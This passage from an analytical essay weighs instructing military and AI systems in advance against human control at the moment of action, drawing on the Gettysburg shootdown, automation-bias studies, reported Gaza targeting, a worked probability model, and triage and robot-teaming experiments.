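The preparation was no better. The Gettysburg was responsible for the strike group's air defence, but had spent only 7 of the previous 45 days with the group and took no part in planning that day's strikes. The air defence briefing for the mission hadn't reached every unit. Commanders then reassigned some of the strike jets to air defence during the evening, which surprised the Gettysburg's captain enough that he called his superiors about it.

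Press accounts of the investigation don't give the time the captain had before the first launch. The ship fired the two missiles about a minute apart. Someone called over the radio, "Stop shooting at us," but the battle watch captain gave no order to cease fire for almost five minutes after the first report. That is about sixty times ARI's minimum, though only an order within the first minute could have stopped the second missile.

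The investigators concluded that the captain's decision was wrong given all the information available to him, and that he had low situation awareness, which his team couldn't help him regain. The two findings are compatible if "available" means information he could have obtained. The carrier's crew were guiding those jets in to land, so somebody knew whose they were, but as at Minab, the information didn't reach the person who needed it.

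This was also a demanding form of realtime control, because a person had to decide on each launch. Requiring approval didn't protect the pilots, since a captain who believes a missile is heading for his ships has good reason to approve the launch.

### When people follow the machine's advice

On the Gettysburg, people had to interpret faulty and conflicting data themselves. With AI decision support, software draws a conclusion first, and a person has to decide whether to accept it. Automation bias is the tendency to accept such output without enough checking, even despite warning signs.

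Two studies published in 2024 tested reliance on machine advice in military tasks. *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, by the cognitive scientist Colin Holbrook and colleagues, describes an experiment in which people decided whether figures in a simulated drone mission were enemies or civilians. A robot then agreed or disagreed with them at random. When it disagreed, participants reversed their judgement in most cases, and their final judgements were considerably less accurate than their initial ones.

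Deferring to a second opinion is reasonable when you have had only a brief look and think the adviser is competent. The participants in the experiment had no way to tell that the advice was random, and a real operator would be in the same position if a targeting system started to fail. The participants weren't soldiers, though, and nobody died if they were wrong.

In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to identify aircraft with advice from a person or an AI system. People who knew least about AI were slightly inclined to distrust it. Those who knew a little relied on it too much, and this over-reliance levelled off among those who knew most. On this evidence, a short introduction to AI could lead operators to rely on it too much until further training improved their judgement.

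People don't always defer to a machine's advice. *Warfare at AI Speed and the Extended Meaningful Human Control Problem* (Amoroso, Mauri and Tamburrini, 2026) mentions "selective adherence", in which people accept advice when it fits what they already believed. For example, an operator who assumes that every young man in a district is a fighter would reject the system's advice only when that advice is to hold fire.

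### Extended control and scarce time

Amoroso and colleagues argue for "extended meaningful human control", which would cover decision support as well as autonomous weapons. People would have to be able to judge whether the software's inferences are true, form a considered view of its recommendations, estimate what an attack would do, and reject advice. Someone with only the formal power to say no would not have control in this sense.

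They distinguish between time pressure that is inherent in a situation and time pressure that commanders create. Their example of inherent pressure is nuclear early warning, where less than 30 minutes usually pass between a missile's launch and its impact. Faster AI detection should give leaders more time to decide. But people have to verify the warning because a false alarm could start a nuclear war, and warnings from opaque software take longer to verify. If, hypothetically, AI detected a launch three minutes sooner but its warning took four minutes longer to check, leaders would have one minute less to decide.

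Their example of scarcity that commanders create is Israel's bombing of Gaza after the Hamas attack of 7 October 2023. They rely on investigations by +972 Magazine and Local Call, whose sources were mostly anonymous. One source said AI had raised the number of targets from 50 a year to 100 a day. Another compared the work to a factory and said superiors judged staff by how many targets they produced.

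The best-known claim concerns Lavender, a system that reportedly marked individual men as suspected militants. One source said he spent about 20 seconds on each target before authorising a bombing, mainly to check that the person was male. The sources also said the system made what they regarded as errors in about 10% of cases.

The Israeli military rejected this account in 2024. It said it doesn't use an AI system to identify militants or predict whether someone is one, that the system in question is a database for cross-checking intelligence, and that analysts must examine each target independently. Outsiders can't settle the disagreement over the software or the human review without access to the records.

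If the sources are right, the review did almost nothing to catch the most important error, which was marking a man with no link to a militant group. Checking that a target is male would catch only a woman marked by mistake. The length of a review matters less than what people check during it. Twenty seconds is four times ARI's minimum, so these reviews would have met a rule based on time alone.

Nothing about the targets seems to have required 20-second reviews. At 10 minutes per target, reviewing 100 targets a day would take about 17 hours, or two or three people's shifts. This is only an illustration, because the figure of 100 a day and the 20-second reviews come from reports about different systems. An army that can afford the bombs can usually also pay two more analysts, though properly investigating each person could take far longer than 10 minutes.

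Amoroso and colleagues say analysts defer to the system partly because the recommended target is on the screen, while the reasons to doubt it are elsewhere and take effort to find. The first suggestion also anchors the analyst's later thinking, much as Wood warned. Analysts have a career incentive to defer as well, because they can expect personal blame if they wrongly override the system but can blame the machine if they accept a bad recommendation.

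### The moral crumple zone

Accepting the recommendation may still not protect the operator from blame. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish coined the term "moral crumple zone" for cases in which a person takes the blame for the failure of an automated system that they had little control over. The term refers to the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. The operator similarly takes the blame, which protects the technology and the organisation that chose it.

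The officer on ARI's destroyer is an obvious candidate. If the boat turned out to be a fishing vessel, the log would show her approval and when she gave it, but not the questions she had no time to ask. She might have approved because agreeing felt safe, and investigators might have blamed her anyway.

Not every operator who gets the blame is in a crumple zone. A fair test is whether a competent person with the same information and time could have been expected to choose differently. The Gettysburg's captain is a mixed case. The Navy removed him from command about a month after the shootdown, and the investigators called his decision "neither responsible nor prudent", partly because he had been able to understand and reduce the problems with his ship. But they also wrote that people at several levels could have prevented the shootdown. According to TWZ, the Navy later found that the IFF fault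 affected other ships too.

Vice Admiral George Wikoff, who commanded US naval forces in Europe and Africa, accepted some of the blame, writing that he himself had failed to assess the accumulated risk. The Navy says it held others accountable, but it blacked out their names and any punishments, so the public can't judge whether the captain took more than his share of the blame.

### Interface, staffing and training

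People who favour realtime control can fairly reply that the problems these operators faced are not inherent in letting a person decide at the moment of action. The Patriot crew lacked a data link, the Gettysburg's crew had a broken IFF and too little practice with the group, and the analysts in Gaza reportedly had superiors who counted targets. The Defense Science Board recommended more operator involvement in the Patriot, supported by better software, displays and training.

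The Navy took the same view of the shootdown by the cruiser Gettysburg. U.S. Fleet Forces Command's *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025) attributes it to too little joint training, weak cohesion in the strike group and a lack of "forceful backup", meaning nobody challenged the decision firmly enough. The Aviationist's *U.S. Navy Releases Findings of Investigation on USS Truman’s Eventful Deployment* (2025) reports that officials repeatedly called the shootdown preventable despite the pressure of combat. The Navy has since spent more than $55 million to fix defects in its ships' combat system and started 15 training initiatives.

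The driving experiments also suggest that design can save a useful amount of time. In the few studies that compared them directly, Zhang and colleagues found that drivers responded about 1.4 seconds sooner to a sound or a vibration than to a purely visual alert. Together with the second that practice saved, that could matter a great deal to someone with five seconds. (The savings might not simply add up, and a faster reaction isn't necessarily a better decision.)

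For decision support, Amoroso and colleagues want interfaces that slow people down at the most serious decisions and training that teaches them to doubt the software. *Governing Acceleration*, an essay in the Oxford Political Review by the Oxford undergraduate Anisha Mohammed, suggests separate teams to challenge the software's recommendations. Such teams would help with a planned air strike, but a ship under missile attack has no time to convene them. The design of the handover is a matter for layered command.

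The reply is strongest where operators lacked information or practice, and weaker where the threat arrives too fast. It also assumes that armed forces will fix these faults before the next war. There is some reason to doubt this, because crews in both 2003 and 2024 had trouble with IFF and an incomplete picture of the air around them, even though the 2003 shootdowns had led to official recommendations. An operator can sometimes allow for a known fault, for example by demanding a second source before firing. The people on watch aboard the Gettysburg couldn't, because nobody had told them their IFF wasn't working.

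## A worked calculation of the trade-off

Van Diggelen and colleagues do not quantify the trade-off between deliberation time and context information. A small model can illustrate how it works, but the model comes from no published source and all its numbers are invented.

### One look, then a decision

A person looks once at a scene that is in one of two states, such as a building that is either occupied or empty. Each state calls for a different response. The person thinks for t minutes without looking again, and a machine then carries out the decision.

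Before thinking, the person can only guess, and a guess is right half the time. After t minutes, the chance that the person has worked out the right response is 1 − e^(−t/D), where e is about 2.718 and D is the time scale of deliberation. If D is 10 minutes, that chance is 63% after 10 minutes and 86% after 20.

Meanwhile the scene may change. The chance that it hasn't changed is e^(−t/S), where S is the time scale of change. If it has changed, the two states are equally likely, so a decision based on the old state is right half the time.

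To do better than a guess, the person has to have worked out the answer and the scene has to have stayed the same. If these are independent, the chance of both is the product of the two expressions. In every other case the decision is right half the time, so the overall chance of a right decision is

P = 1/2 + 1/2 · e^(−t/S) · (1 − e^(−t/D)).

With no thinking time, P is 1/2. After a very long time P falls back to 1/2, because the person has an excellent answer to a question that no longer applies. The best moment is in between, where another instant of thought gains as much as it loses. Setting the derivative of P to zero gives

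(1 + S/D) · e^(−t/D) = 1,

and therefore

t = D · ln(1 + S/D).

The steadier the situation, the longer the person should think, but the best thinking time grows slowly because most of the benefit of thinking comes early.

### Slow and fast scenes

With D fixed at 10 minutes, the formulas give:

| Time scale of change (S) | Best thinking time | Chance of a right decision |
|---|---|---|
| 1 minute | About 1 minute | 0.52 |
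| 10 minutes | About 7 minutes | 0.63 |
| 60 minutes | About 19.5 minutes | 0.81 |
| 600 minutes | About 41 minutes | 0.96 |

When S is 60 minutes, the exact moment matters little, since anything from 15 to 30 minutes of thought gives a chance of at least 0.79. The chance is about 0.68 at five minutes, because the person has barely thought, and about the same at an hour, because their knowledge of the situation is old.

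When S is 1 minute, no single moment of decision works. The best one is hardly better than tossing a coin.

At the best moment, P depends only on the ratio of S to D. For the person to be right 90% of the time, S must be about 17 times D. Training people to think faster therefore helps as much as slowing the scene by the same factor, but the benefit is limited. If training cut D from 10 minutes to 1 in the fast scene, P would still be only 0.63.

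The curve for deliberation has some support in psychology. *An Overview of Models for Response Times and Processes in Cognitive Tests* describes success rising exponentially towards a limit as people get more time. *Dynamic combination of sensory and reward information under time pressure* fitted a similar curve to a perceptual task that involved judging dots in time windows of 0.7 to 4.2 seconds. The fitted curve starts at a chance level of one half and, unlike the model here, includes a delay before accuracy starts to rise. Judging dots for four seconds is very different from judging an air strike for twenty minutes, and the limit need not be 100%, since some people would get a hard moral question wrong however long they had.

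The jellybean question that Tinghög and colleagues asked gives a rough estimate of D for an easy problem. If people used exactly the time they were given, the 34% error rate at seven seconds would imply a D of 18 seconds, and the 18% error rate at 20 seconds would imply a D of 20 seconds. The two estimates may be close by luck, since nobody reported how long each person thought.

Experiments with AI agents in computer games show both sides of the trade-off. *Real-Time Reasoning Agents in Evolving Environments* (Wen, Ye and colleagues, 2025) compared agents that plan at length with agents that react at once, in games that keep running while the agent thinks. As time pressure rose, the planners' average score fell from 0.92 to 0.05 out of 1. One planner steered a snake into a wall because the snake had moved while the agent was planning. The quick agents coped with time pressure, but their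 score fell from 0.89 to 0.15 as the games got harder. An agent that combined the two methods scored 0.50 or more throughout both tests.

More thinking can also make results worse, as the model predicts it will past the peak. *Realtime-Bench* (Tang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested six AI models on 50 web and game tasks with low and high reasoning effort. When the scene froze while the AI was thinking, more effort helped all six. When the scene advanced with each word or word fragment the AI produced, high effort cut the success rate of Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 from 44% to 30% but raised that of Moonshot's Kimi K3 from 24% to 36%. Perhaps Claude was past its peak and Kimi hadn't reached its own, though the two differ in many other ways.

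### A conditional rule

The person in the fast scene fails because they have to look and think in the same moment. A conditional rule separates the two tasks. People spend an hour thinking and write down what the machine should do in each state, and the machine checks the state when it acts.

After an hour with D at 10 minutes, the rule is almost certainly right (about 99.9%). Suppose the machine's sensors identify the state correctly 90% of the time, and the rule's authors foresaw 80% of the scenes the machine will meet. In the other 20%, what the machine does is no better than a coin toss. The chance of a right decision is then about

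0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.82.

S does not appear in this calculation because the machine checks the scene at the last moment. In the slow scene, the rule is barely better than a single well-timed decision, at 0.82 against 0.81, and it would be worse if its writers had foreseen fewer than about 77% of scenes. The rule is far better in the fast scene, at 0.82 against 0.52. Even if its writers had foreseen only 5% of scenes, it would narrowly beat the best single decision in the fast scene.

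This result supports the advice of van Diggelen and colleagues to make moral decisions earlier, as long as the early decision specifies an action for each case instead of assuming one case will occur. The errors that remain under such a rule come from the sensors and from scenes nobody foresaw, two of the gaps in advance knowledge described earlier, so another week of thought would add almost nothing.

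### Passing unforeseen scenes to a person

The machine could instead pass the unforeseen scenes to a person who has a live picture. The picture keeps the person's information current, so the chance of a right decision after t minutes is 1 − 1/2 · e^(−t/D), which is about 0.55 after one minute and 0.82 after ten. Across all scenes, the chance of a right decision is about 0.83 if the person has one minute and 0.88 if they have ten.

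One minute of human judgement therefore adds about one percentage point, and ten minutes add about six. In this calculation, a person who is given the decision at the last moment contributes little, even with perfect information.

This whole gain depends on the machine recognising unforeseen scenes. If it recognises only half of them, the gain halves. If it treats them all as familiar, it never hands over a decision and the result stays at 0.82. For example, if the software classifies a wedding party as a group of fighters, it won't hand the decision to a person. Van Diggelen and colleagues describe a team design pattern in which a machine uses a model of morality only to recognise that a situation is morally sensitive, and a person then decides. They call this a light form of moral agency, but all of the gain here depends on it.

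The opposite mistake, passing a familiar scene to the person, also does harm. If the person has one minute, the chance of a right decision on that scene falls from 90% to 55%, and passing on just 3 or 4% of the familiar scenes by mistake would cancel the benefit. With ten minutes per scene, false alarms do much less harm, but they take up the person's time and could leave less than ten minutes for each scene.

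The model's assumptions also favour live pictures. It assumes that the person takes in every change and that earlier thinking remains useful afterwards. In one of the tests by Tang and colleagues, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had to take cancelled cruises off sale. It removed them, but an update then put one back. The AI received the updated screen six seconds later, yet moved on and left the cruise on sale.

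Schneider, Schneider and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason in Real-Time*, trained a small AI model to play the game Snake and measured how its score changed when it received new observations while still reasoning. Under the mildest of the three levels of time pressure compared, its score on familiar tasks rose from 0.56 to 0.94. Under the two harsher levels, it rose by only 0.03 and 0.05. Live information may also help people much less when time is short, but a result from a computer game does not establish that.

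### Rules and standards

Lawmakers face a related choice between rules and standards. A speed limit is a rule, because lawmakers fix its content before anyone drives. "Drive carefully" is a standard, because a court decides what it required after the event. The legal scholar Louis Kaplow argues in *Rules Versus Standards* (1992) that rules typically cost more to create, while standards cost more for people to interpret and for courts to apply.

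An order to attack tanks only outside the village is a rule in this sense. The duty not to cause excessive harm to civilians is a standard, and an operator in realtime control has to work out what it means for the building on the screen. (The operator doesn't have the last word, since a court may later disagree.)

Kaplow's analysis suggests that rules are most useful where similar situations recur. In the model, an hour spent on a rule that covers 100 scenes comes to 36 seconds per scene. A person who spent ten minutes on each scene would need nearly 17 hours. Writing a rule for a situation that arises only once may be wasted effort.

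Kaplow also distinguishes when people fix a law's content from how detailed the law is. A detailed rule is less likely to cover cases it shouldn't or miss cases it should, but a machine has to detect every detail. Suppose extra conditions raise the share of foreseen scenes from 80% to 90%. If the sensors stay 90% accurate, P rises to 0.86. If the new conditions are harder to detect and accuracy falls to 80%, P drops to 0.77, which is worse than the simple rule. "Outside the village" may therefore be a better condition than "not near people who seem to be fleeing", even though the second is closer to what the commander cares about.

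### What waiting is worth

Economists have studied a different reason to delay, which is to learn more before doing something irreversible. The OECD uses the term quasi-option value for the value of the information gained by delaying an irreversible commitment. It credits the idea to work published in 1974 by Arrow and Fisher and by Henry. *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics* (Fisher, 1997) relates it to later work on investment, where waiting has value if the investment is irreversible, its returns are uncertain, and waiting resolves the uncertainty.

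Suppose a commander is 90% sure that a building is a military target, and counts a wrongful attack as 3 units of harm and a missed threat as 1. Attacking now has an expected harm of 0.1 × 3 = 0.3, and never attacking has one of 0.9 × 1 = 0.9, so attacking is better if those are the only choices. But if a drone could settle the question in ten minutes, waiting would remove the risk of a wrongful attack and leave only the risk that a real target escapes. The expected harm of waiting would be 0.9 times the chance of such an escape, so even at 90% confidence, waiting is better than attacking now if that chance is below one third.

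The person who looks once and then thinks gets none of this value, because no new information arrives. For the same reason, the bomber crew over Belgrade would probably have gained little by circling for another ten minutes. The Patriot crew might have gained a lot by waiting, if the British inquiry was right that the system would probably have reclassified the Tornado.

Waiting is much less attractive when the consequences of holding fire are also irreversible. If the Gettysburg's captain had been right about the missile, he could have lost his ship by waiting to make sure. A conditional rule avoids part of this problem because people finish deliberating beforehand, so the only delay is the time the machine takes to check the facts.

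### Costs, deadlines, enemies and shared mistakes

The model counts every wrong decision equally. A system that makes 18 wrongful attacks in 100 scenes and one that misses 18 threats in 100 both score 0.82, but under the commander's weights the first does three times as much harm.

The weights can also change while people think. *Time-Dependent Utility and Action Under Uncertainty* (2013) analyses choices in which delay makes acting less useful, and shows that people need to be surer before they act. With the weights from the white vans example, the threshold for attacking starts at 75%. If delay halves the harm that the attack can still prevent, the threshold rises to about 86%.

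In the model, delay does harm from the first moment, but some situations have a deadline instead. *Time-Critical Reasoning* (2013) distinguishes gradual urgency from deadlines, before which delay does little or no harm, and from deadlines whose timing is uncertain. If a missile will hit in five minutes, the person can't take the 19.5 minutes that would be the best thinking time for the slow scene. They should use nearly all of the five minutes and would be right about 68% of the time. If nobody knows when the missile will hit, it may be wise to decide sooner.

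The model also treats change and sensor errors as random, but an enemy who learns a rule can deliberately stage scenes in which the rule gives the wrong answer. If deception cut the sensors' accuracy in foreseen scenes from 90% to 30%, P would fall to 0.34, and the machine would do worse than a coin toss, which chance alone never causes in the model.

P describes one decision, but armed forces may give the same rule to many machines. If 100 machines each have a 0.82 chance of being right, about 18 will be wrong on average. If their errors are independent, the number will usually be between 10 and 26. If the machines always err together, there is an 18% chance that all 100 will be wrong at once. Human operators can share mistakes too, particularly if they trained together, but they aren't exact copies of one another.

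## Experiments that compare instructing a machine in advance with deciding alongside it

The model's numbers are invented, so it can't show how real people would do. Researchers at TNO have compared prior and realtime control with real participants, though in a simulated hospital. *Measuring meaningful human control in human–AI teaming* (Van den Bosch, Van Diggelen and colleagues, 2025) describes their experiment, in which participants allocated scarce beds during a pandemic with different kinds of help from AI.

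### Sixteen patients and nine beds

The experiment took place in February 2021, when many people in the Netherlands feared that hospitals would soon have to turn COVID-19 patients away. The 21 participants had higher education but no medical background. Each played a physician who had to send patients to intensive care (three beds), to a ward (six beds) or home. Patients kept arriving, and those who waited got worse and could die. Participants followed a simplified version of the Dutch triage guidelines and used their own judgement where the guidelines did not settle a case.

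Everyone did the task four times, with 16 patients each time:

- alone, without AI
- with advice, where the AI showed statistics on other patients and recommended a treatment, but the person decided
- dividing the patients, where the person left some of them to the AI, which passed back the close calls
- with advance instruction, where the AI decided about all 16 patients using values the person had stated beforehand

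Deciding with advice is realtime control, advance instruction is prior control, and dividing the patients mixes the two.

After the solo round, participants stated their values by saying whether age, gender, marital status and profession should each count when beds are scarce and, if so, whom each should favour. The AI gave each patient 1 point for mild symptoms, 2 for moderate or 3 for severe. It then added a priority score between −1 and +1, which averaged those four characteristics and the patient's fitness. A total of 3 or more meant intensive care, at least 2 but less than 3 meant the ward, and less than 2 meant going home. If the right kind of bed had run out, the patient got the next level of care down.

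Suppose a participant favours older patients, women, married people and care workers. A single, 28-year-old male librarian with moderate symptoms and low fitness then scores 1.2, so the AI sends him home. A married, 62-year-old nurse with the same symptoms and fitness scores 2.6 and gets a ward bed.

### Three measures of control

Van den Bosch and colleagues divide meaningful human control into three measurable parts. Subjective control is how much in control people feel. Normative control is their ability to keep the team within rules set by an outside authority, and moral control is their ability to make the team follow their own values.

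| Measure | What the researchers recorded | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Subjective control | Ratings of overview, time pressure and the quality of decisions; later contentment with four randomly chosen decisions | No significant difference between the four arrangements |
| Normative control | Share of decisions that complied with the guidelines, according to a veteran ambulance nurse | Highest when person and AI divided the patients, then with AI advice; advance instruction no better than working alone |
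| Moral control | Whether decisions matched the values the participant had stated | No link in any arrangement |

Only 54% of all decisions complied with the guidelines. The researchers attributed this to the shortage of beds, which often made compliance impossible. The nurse had judged each patient separately, without knowing how many beds were free, so a participant could break the guidelines just because intensive care was full.

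More patients survived with AI advice or a division of patients than with advance instruction or working alone. The last two did not differ significantly (p = 0.06).

Participants reported the lowest moral load after advance instruction, meaning they felt less responsible, reluctant or uncomfortable about the choices. They also liked this arrangement least and found it the least believable, and several said they felt less involved. A lower moral load could be a relief or a sign that people have stopped caring about the outcome. The result also complicates van Diggelen and colleagues' suggestion that control up to the last moment may protect drone pilots emotionally, since participants reported a higher moral load when they stayed closer to the decisions. But the patients were fictional, and nobody measured how participants felt weeks later.

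Van den Bosch and colleagues conclude that prior control over AI contributes little to meaningful human control. The results for compliance and survival support this for the AI they built. The self-ratings are weaker evidence, because the lack of a significant difference among 19 people (the test result corresponds to a p-value of about 0.10) doesn't rule out a real one. The questions were also indirect, and none was about whether the participant could influence the AI. The researchers acknowledge that people could have felt they had no control over the AI and still agreed that care was distributed well among patients.

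### Why stated values did not predict decisions

The moral control result is less damaging to prior control than it looks. The researchers scored each decision from −1 (against the participant's stated values) to +1 (in line with them). The averages for the four arrangements were between −0.22 and 0.12, statistically indistinguishable from zero. Instructing a machine in advance is pointless if people can't say beforehand what they will care about later.

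Van den Bosch and colleagues mostly blame their own method. They think a few direct questions were not enough to make people reflect deeply, and that it would have been better to present situations where participants could express their values through choices. They also consider that participants may have had no moral views on things like marital status, or that the patient cards may have been too abstract to stir any feeling.

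Their data give another reason to doubt the measure. The average was also close to zero (−0.14) under advance instruction, even though the AI was using the participant's answers. A measure that couldn't detect those values in software that had them built in can't show that people ignored theirs. Part of the problem is that, for a participant who favoured married patients, the scoring counted sending a married patient home as going against that value, apparently even if the patient had only mild symptoms and didn't need a bed.

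### Why the test may be unfair to prior control

The participants gave the AI very little instruction. They answered at most eight questions and couldn't change the thresholds, test the AI on sample patients or correct it afterwards. By contrast, a team of specialists would develop Devitt's advance control directive through repeated simulations.

A rehearsal would have brought up cases that the questions didn't. One such case pairs a severely ill 70-year-old of average fitness who doesn't work in healthcare with a participant who thinks none of the four characteristics should count. The published rules still deduct a little for age, so the patient scores 2.9 and goes to the ward, even if all three intensive care beds are empty. Nobody asked participants whether they would accept this. Some might have done so as a way to save beds, while others would surely have objected.

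The AI also didn't plan ahead, and gave an intensive care bed to each patient who qualified until none were left. Van den Bosch and colleagues report that many participants realized that strict compliance early on would leave no beds for later patients. They might, for example, send a severely ill but fairly fit patient to the ward to keep a bed for somebody worse, though the experiment couldn't establish how often people did this or whether it worked. A conditional rule could have told the AI to reserve the last bed for certain patients, but participants had no way to write one. All 21 were in effect testing the same simple formula with small adjustments, so the results are weak evidence of how a better rule would have done.

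The participants also said they had not felt much time pressure. The experiment therefore didn't create the situation where the case for prior control is strongest, which is when people can't decide in the moment.

Two features of the design make the comparisons less certain. Everyone worked alone first, so they may have done better with AI advice partly because they had practised. Each arrangement also had its own series of 16 patients. The researchers made the series similar, but differences between the patients could still explain some of the differences in compliance and survival.

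In other respects the test favored prior control, because the AI had accurate data on every patient, nobody tried to deceive it, and every case fitted its formula. None of these conditions is guaranteed for a weapon in combat.

### Health professionals and the missing override

Van der Waa and colleagues had tested an earlier version of the task in November 2020, in an interview study with seven health professionals, some of whom had done triage as volunteers. The professionals thought aloud while they worked and then discussed each arrangement they had tried. They all followed the same order, with advance instruction last, though technical problems kept one professional from dividing patients with the AI.

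None of the seven participants felt that stating values beforehand gave them control, although some noticed that the AI was following those values. Six liked the autonomous AI least, and the seventh accepted it only if a person could overrule it. They also felt least responsible for patients when the AI was autonomous. This challenges van der Waa and colleagues' view that instructions given beforehand can provide meaningful human control, because that view requires people to experience control.

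Van der Waa and colleagues suggest that the delay made people feel less in control, since they felt in control when they saw the effects of their choices quickly and less so when the effects came much later. The delay may be the cause, but in the same round the professionals also lost the power to overrule the AI, and they complained mostly about that. The study therefore can't separate the effect of the delay from the effect of having no override.

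Participants were supposed to watch the AI and learn how it applied their values so they could improve its instructions next time, but it worked too fast for some of them. One said, "If I read one explanation, I miss out on three other patients".

The professionals felt most in control when the AI advised them, but many changed their decision when it disagreed. The researchers had based the AI's advice on the choices of ten people without medical expertise, who had judged the patients as if beds were unlimited, but the professionals assumed that it reflected what doctors generally do. This looks like automation bias, and it shows how unreliable the feeling of control can be.

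### Eight soldiers and a robot dog

Van Diggelen and colleagues had eight soldiers walk through a military scenario on a treadmill in virtual reality. After an explosion in a block of flats, one team of soldiers and robots searched for victims while another covertly looked for possible attackers. The dog-like robots carried cameras, heat sensors and microphones but no weapons. In some scenes the robot was in view, and in others it worked out of sight or lost its connection.

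Several soldiers said that meaningful human control was important but shouldn't add to their workload by making them approve many of the robot's activities. They also said they felt less in control when the robot was out of sight and they didn't know what it was doing. These concerns conflict because keeping track of a robot that is out of sight takes some of a soldier's attention.

The researchers took the complaint about workload as a reason to invest in prior control, but the soldiers had not compared the two kinds of control. At a workshop a week later, the soldiers pointed out that missions seldom go entirely to plan. They thought it might be feasible to prepare for likely deviations with detailed what-if scenarios and an instruction for each, in effect a set of conditional rules. They still wanted people to remain responsible and robots to play a supporting role.

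The trial was meant to collect early feedback on a design. It recorded opinions about control but did not test whether soldiers made better decisions in advance or in real time.

### Two firefighting robots

Verhagen, Neerincx and Tielman (2025), in *Agent Allocation of Moral Decisions in Human-Agent Teams*, studied what people do when a machine chooses which moral decisions to make itself. They recruited 72 people, mostly young and well educated, through their university and personal contacts. Each participant supervised two simulated robots, one after the other, in a burning office building. The decisions included whether to put out a fire before evacuating a victim, and whether to send firefighters in to rescue someone with critical injuries.

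The robots estimated each decision's moral sensitivity on a scale from 0 to 6. The researchers had built these estimates from ratings by 54 people, with advice from the Rotterdam fire brigade. The less autonomous robot passed decisions that scored above 3.5 to the participant, and the more autonomous one passed only those above 5.0. As a result, the less autonomous robot left about 71% of decisions to the participant, and the other about 19%. Participants could take over any decision or hand it back to the robot.

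People trusted the less autonomous robot more on moral matters and agreed more often with how it allocated decisions. The score for meaningful human control was also slightly higher with that robot, at 50.6% against 46.9%. The weakest of five components, which included people's understanding of the robot, determined this score.

Part of the gap in total score reflects the researchers' view of when a person should intervene. Their survey suggested that people became uncomfortable with machines deciding once sensitivity passed 4.2, so they expected participants to take over any decision at or above that level. The less autonomous robot already passed such decisions to the participant, so someone who never intervened got full marks for this component, but would have lost marks with the more autonomous robot.

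Participants could override the more autonomous robot, but when it kept a decision with a sensitivity between 4.2 and 5.0, they took over only 27% of the time on average. In interviews, those who hadn't intervened mostly said they trusted the robots. The power to overrule therefore had fairly little effect by itself.

Participants took over more decisions when the robot showed the possible good and bad consequences of each option, especially when the more autonomous robot had kept a highly sensitive decision for itself. They did not do so when the robot showed which facts had influenced its estimate.

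Verhagen and colleagues conclude that people prefer more involvement. The higher agreement with the less autonomous robot supports this, but the stated preferences are weak evidence. Only 38 of the 72 participants noticed the difference between the robots, and 22 of those preferred the less autonomous one.

The experiment tests how people use realtime control when a machine gives them more or fewer decisions to make. It doesn't test advance instruction, because participants wrote no rules for the robots and could overrule both of them.

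### What carries over to combat

Some of these findings probably apply to combat because they concern how people supervise machines in general. The health professionals and the soldiers had different jobs, but both felt less in control when they couldn't see or change what the machine was doing. Armed forces that rely on prior control should expect the people who wrote the instructions to feel detached from the results. They also have reason to choose defaults carefully, since the firefighting experiment suggests that supervisors will often leave defaults in place.

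The results of the comparison are much harder to transfer to combat. In triage, the guidelines and the person share the purpose of helping patients, and patients don't change tactics in response to earlier decisions. In combat, an enemy can learn a rule and exploit it, which makes fixed instructions riskier than they were in the hospital. But an operator facing a missile may have only a few seconds, so the arrangements that did best in the hospital wouldn't be available. The first difference favors deciding alongside the machine and the second favors instructing it in advance, so the triage result can't show which would work better in war.

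The result might also differ with experienced participants. The lay participants were learning triage while they supervised the AI, and the researchers say trained staff might control it better. Trained staff might also write better instructions.

### Varying lead time and deliberation time separately

None of these four studies varied lead time independently of deliberation time. Outside the laboratory the two usually increase together, because people who decide a day ahead have a day to think. If their decision turns out badly, nobody can tell whether they thought poorly or the situation changed.

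A simulator can separate time to deliberate from knowledge of the situation by pausing while participants think. They would see a scene and have either 1 minute or 20 minutes to decide. The machine would then carry out the decision either at once or after another hour of simulated events. One of the four combinations is a hurried order that takes effect much later. The commander in the tank mission is in a similar position, with minutes to think and then twenty minutes before the drones arrive.

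Some participants would write a conditional rule instead of a single order. The table shows the results expected under the previous section's model, using its slow scene and the same assumptions about sensors and unforeseen scenes.

| Time to think | Order, carried out at once | Order, carried out an hour later | Conditional rule, carried out an hour later |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 minute | 0.55 | 0.52 | 0.53 |
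| 20 minutes | 0.93 | 0.66 | 0.78 |

With these invented numbers, the extra 19 minutes raise the chance of a right decision by 38 percentage points if the machine acts at once, but by only 14 if it acts an hour later. A conditional rule recovers a little under half of the accuracy lost to the delay. Real people might show a different pattern. For example, extra time might help more when the delay is long, because people use it to consider what could change, which the model leaves out. Such a result would strengthen the case for prior control. Repeating the experiment with scenes that change faster would show how soon a single order becomes useless.

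The experiment would need to avoid the problems of the triage study. Researchers should rotate the same scenes through all the conditions, vary the order for each participant, and let participants rehearse and revise their instructions. Participants should be trained personnel. A panel that knows the full circumstances should judge the decisions, and the researchers should count wrongful attacks separately from missed threats. They should also record how long participants spend thinking, since some will use only two of their twenty minutes to decide.

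To measure moral control, the researchers could later show participants each scene as it was when the machine acted and ask them, without a time limit, what the machine should have done. The researchers could then compare the machine's action with a considered choice about a concrete case. Van den Bosch and colleagues suggest a similar method, in which people make the same decision again and then discuss it in an interview.

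Such an experiment need not be very large. If the decisions were independent, researchers would need roughly 360 in each condition, or 23 people making 16 decisions each, to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between 60% and 70% right decisions. The real number would be higher, because one person's decisions tend to resemble each other.

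## Combining both kinds of control in layered command

Armed forces can combine prior and realtime control in a single mission. Van Diggelen and colleagues recommend making moral decisions as early as possible and keeping realtime control for last-minute changes to the plan. In the resulting layered command, people make a series of decisions, from policy to the moment of action, each narrowing or correcting the earlier ones. The advice leaves open who may change an earlier decision and what the machine should do if it needs a human decision and nobody answers.

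### The surveillance drone

Van Diggelen and colleagues use team design patterns, which are reusable descriptions of who does which task and when, to show how people and machines could divide the work. Their main example is an unarmed drone that surveys an area from low altitude. Flying low gives a better view but intrudes on the privacy of anyone below.

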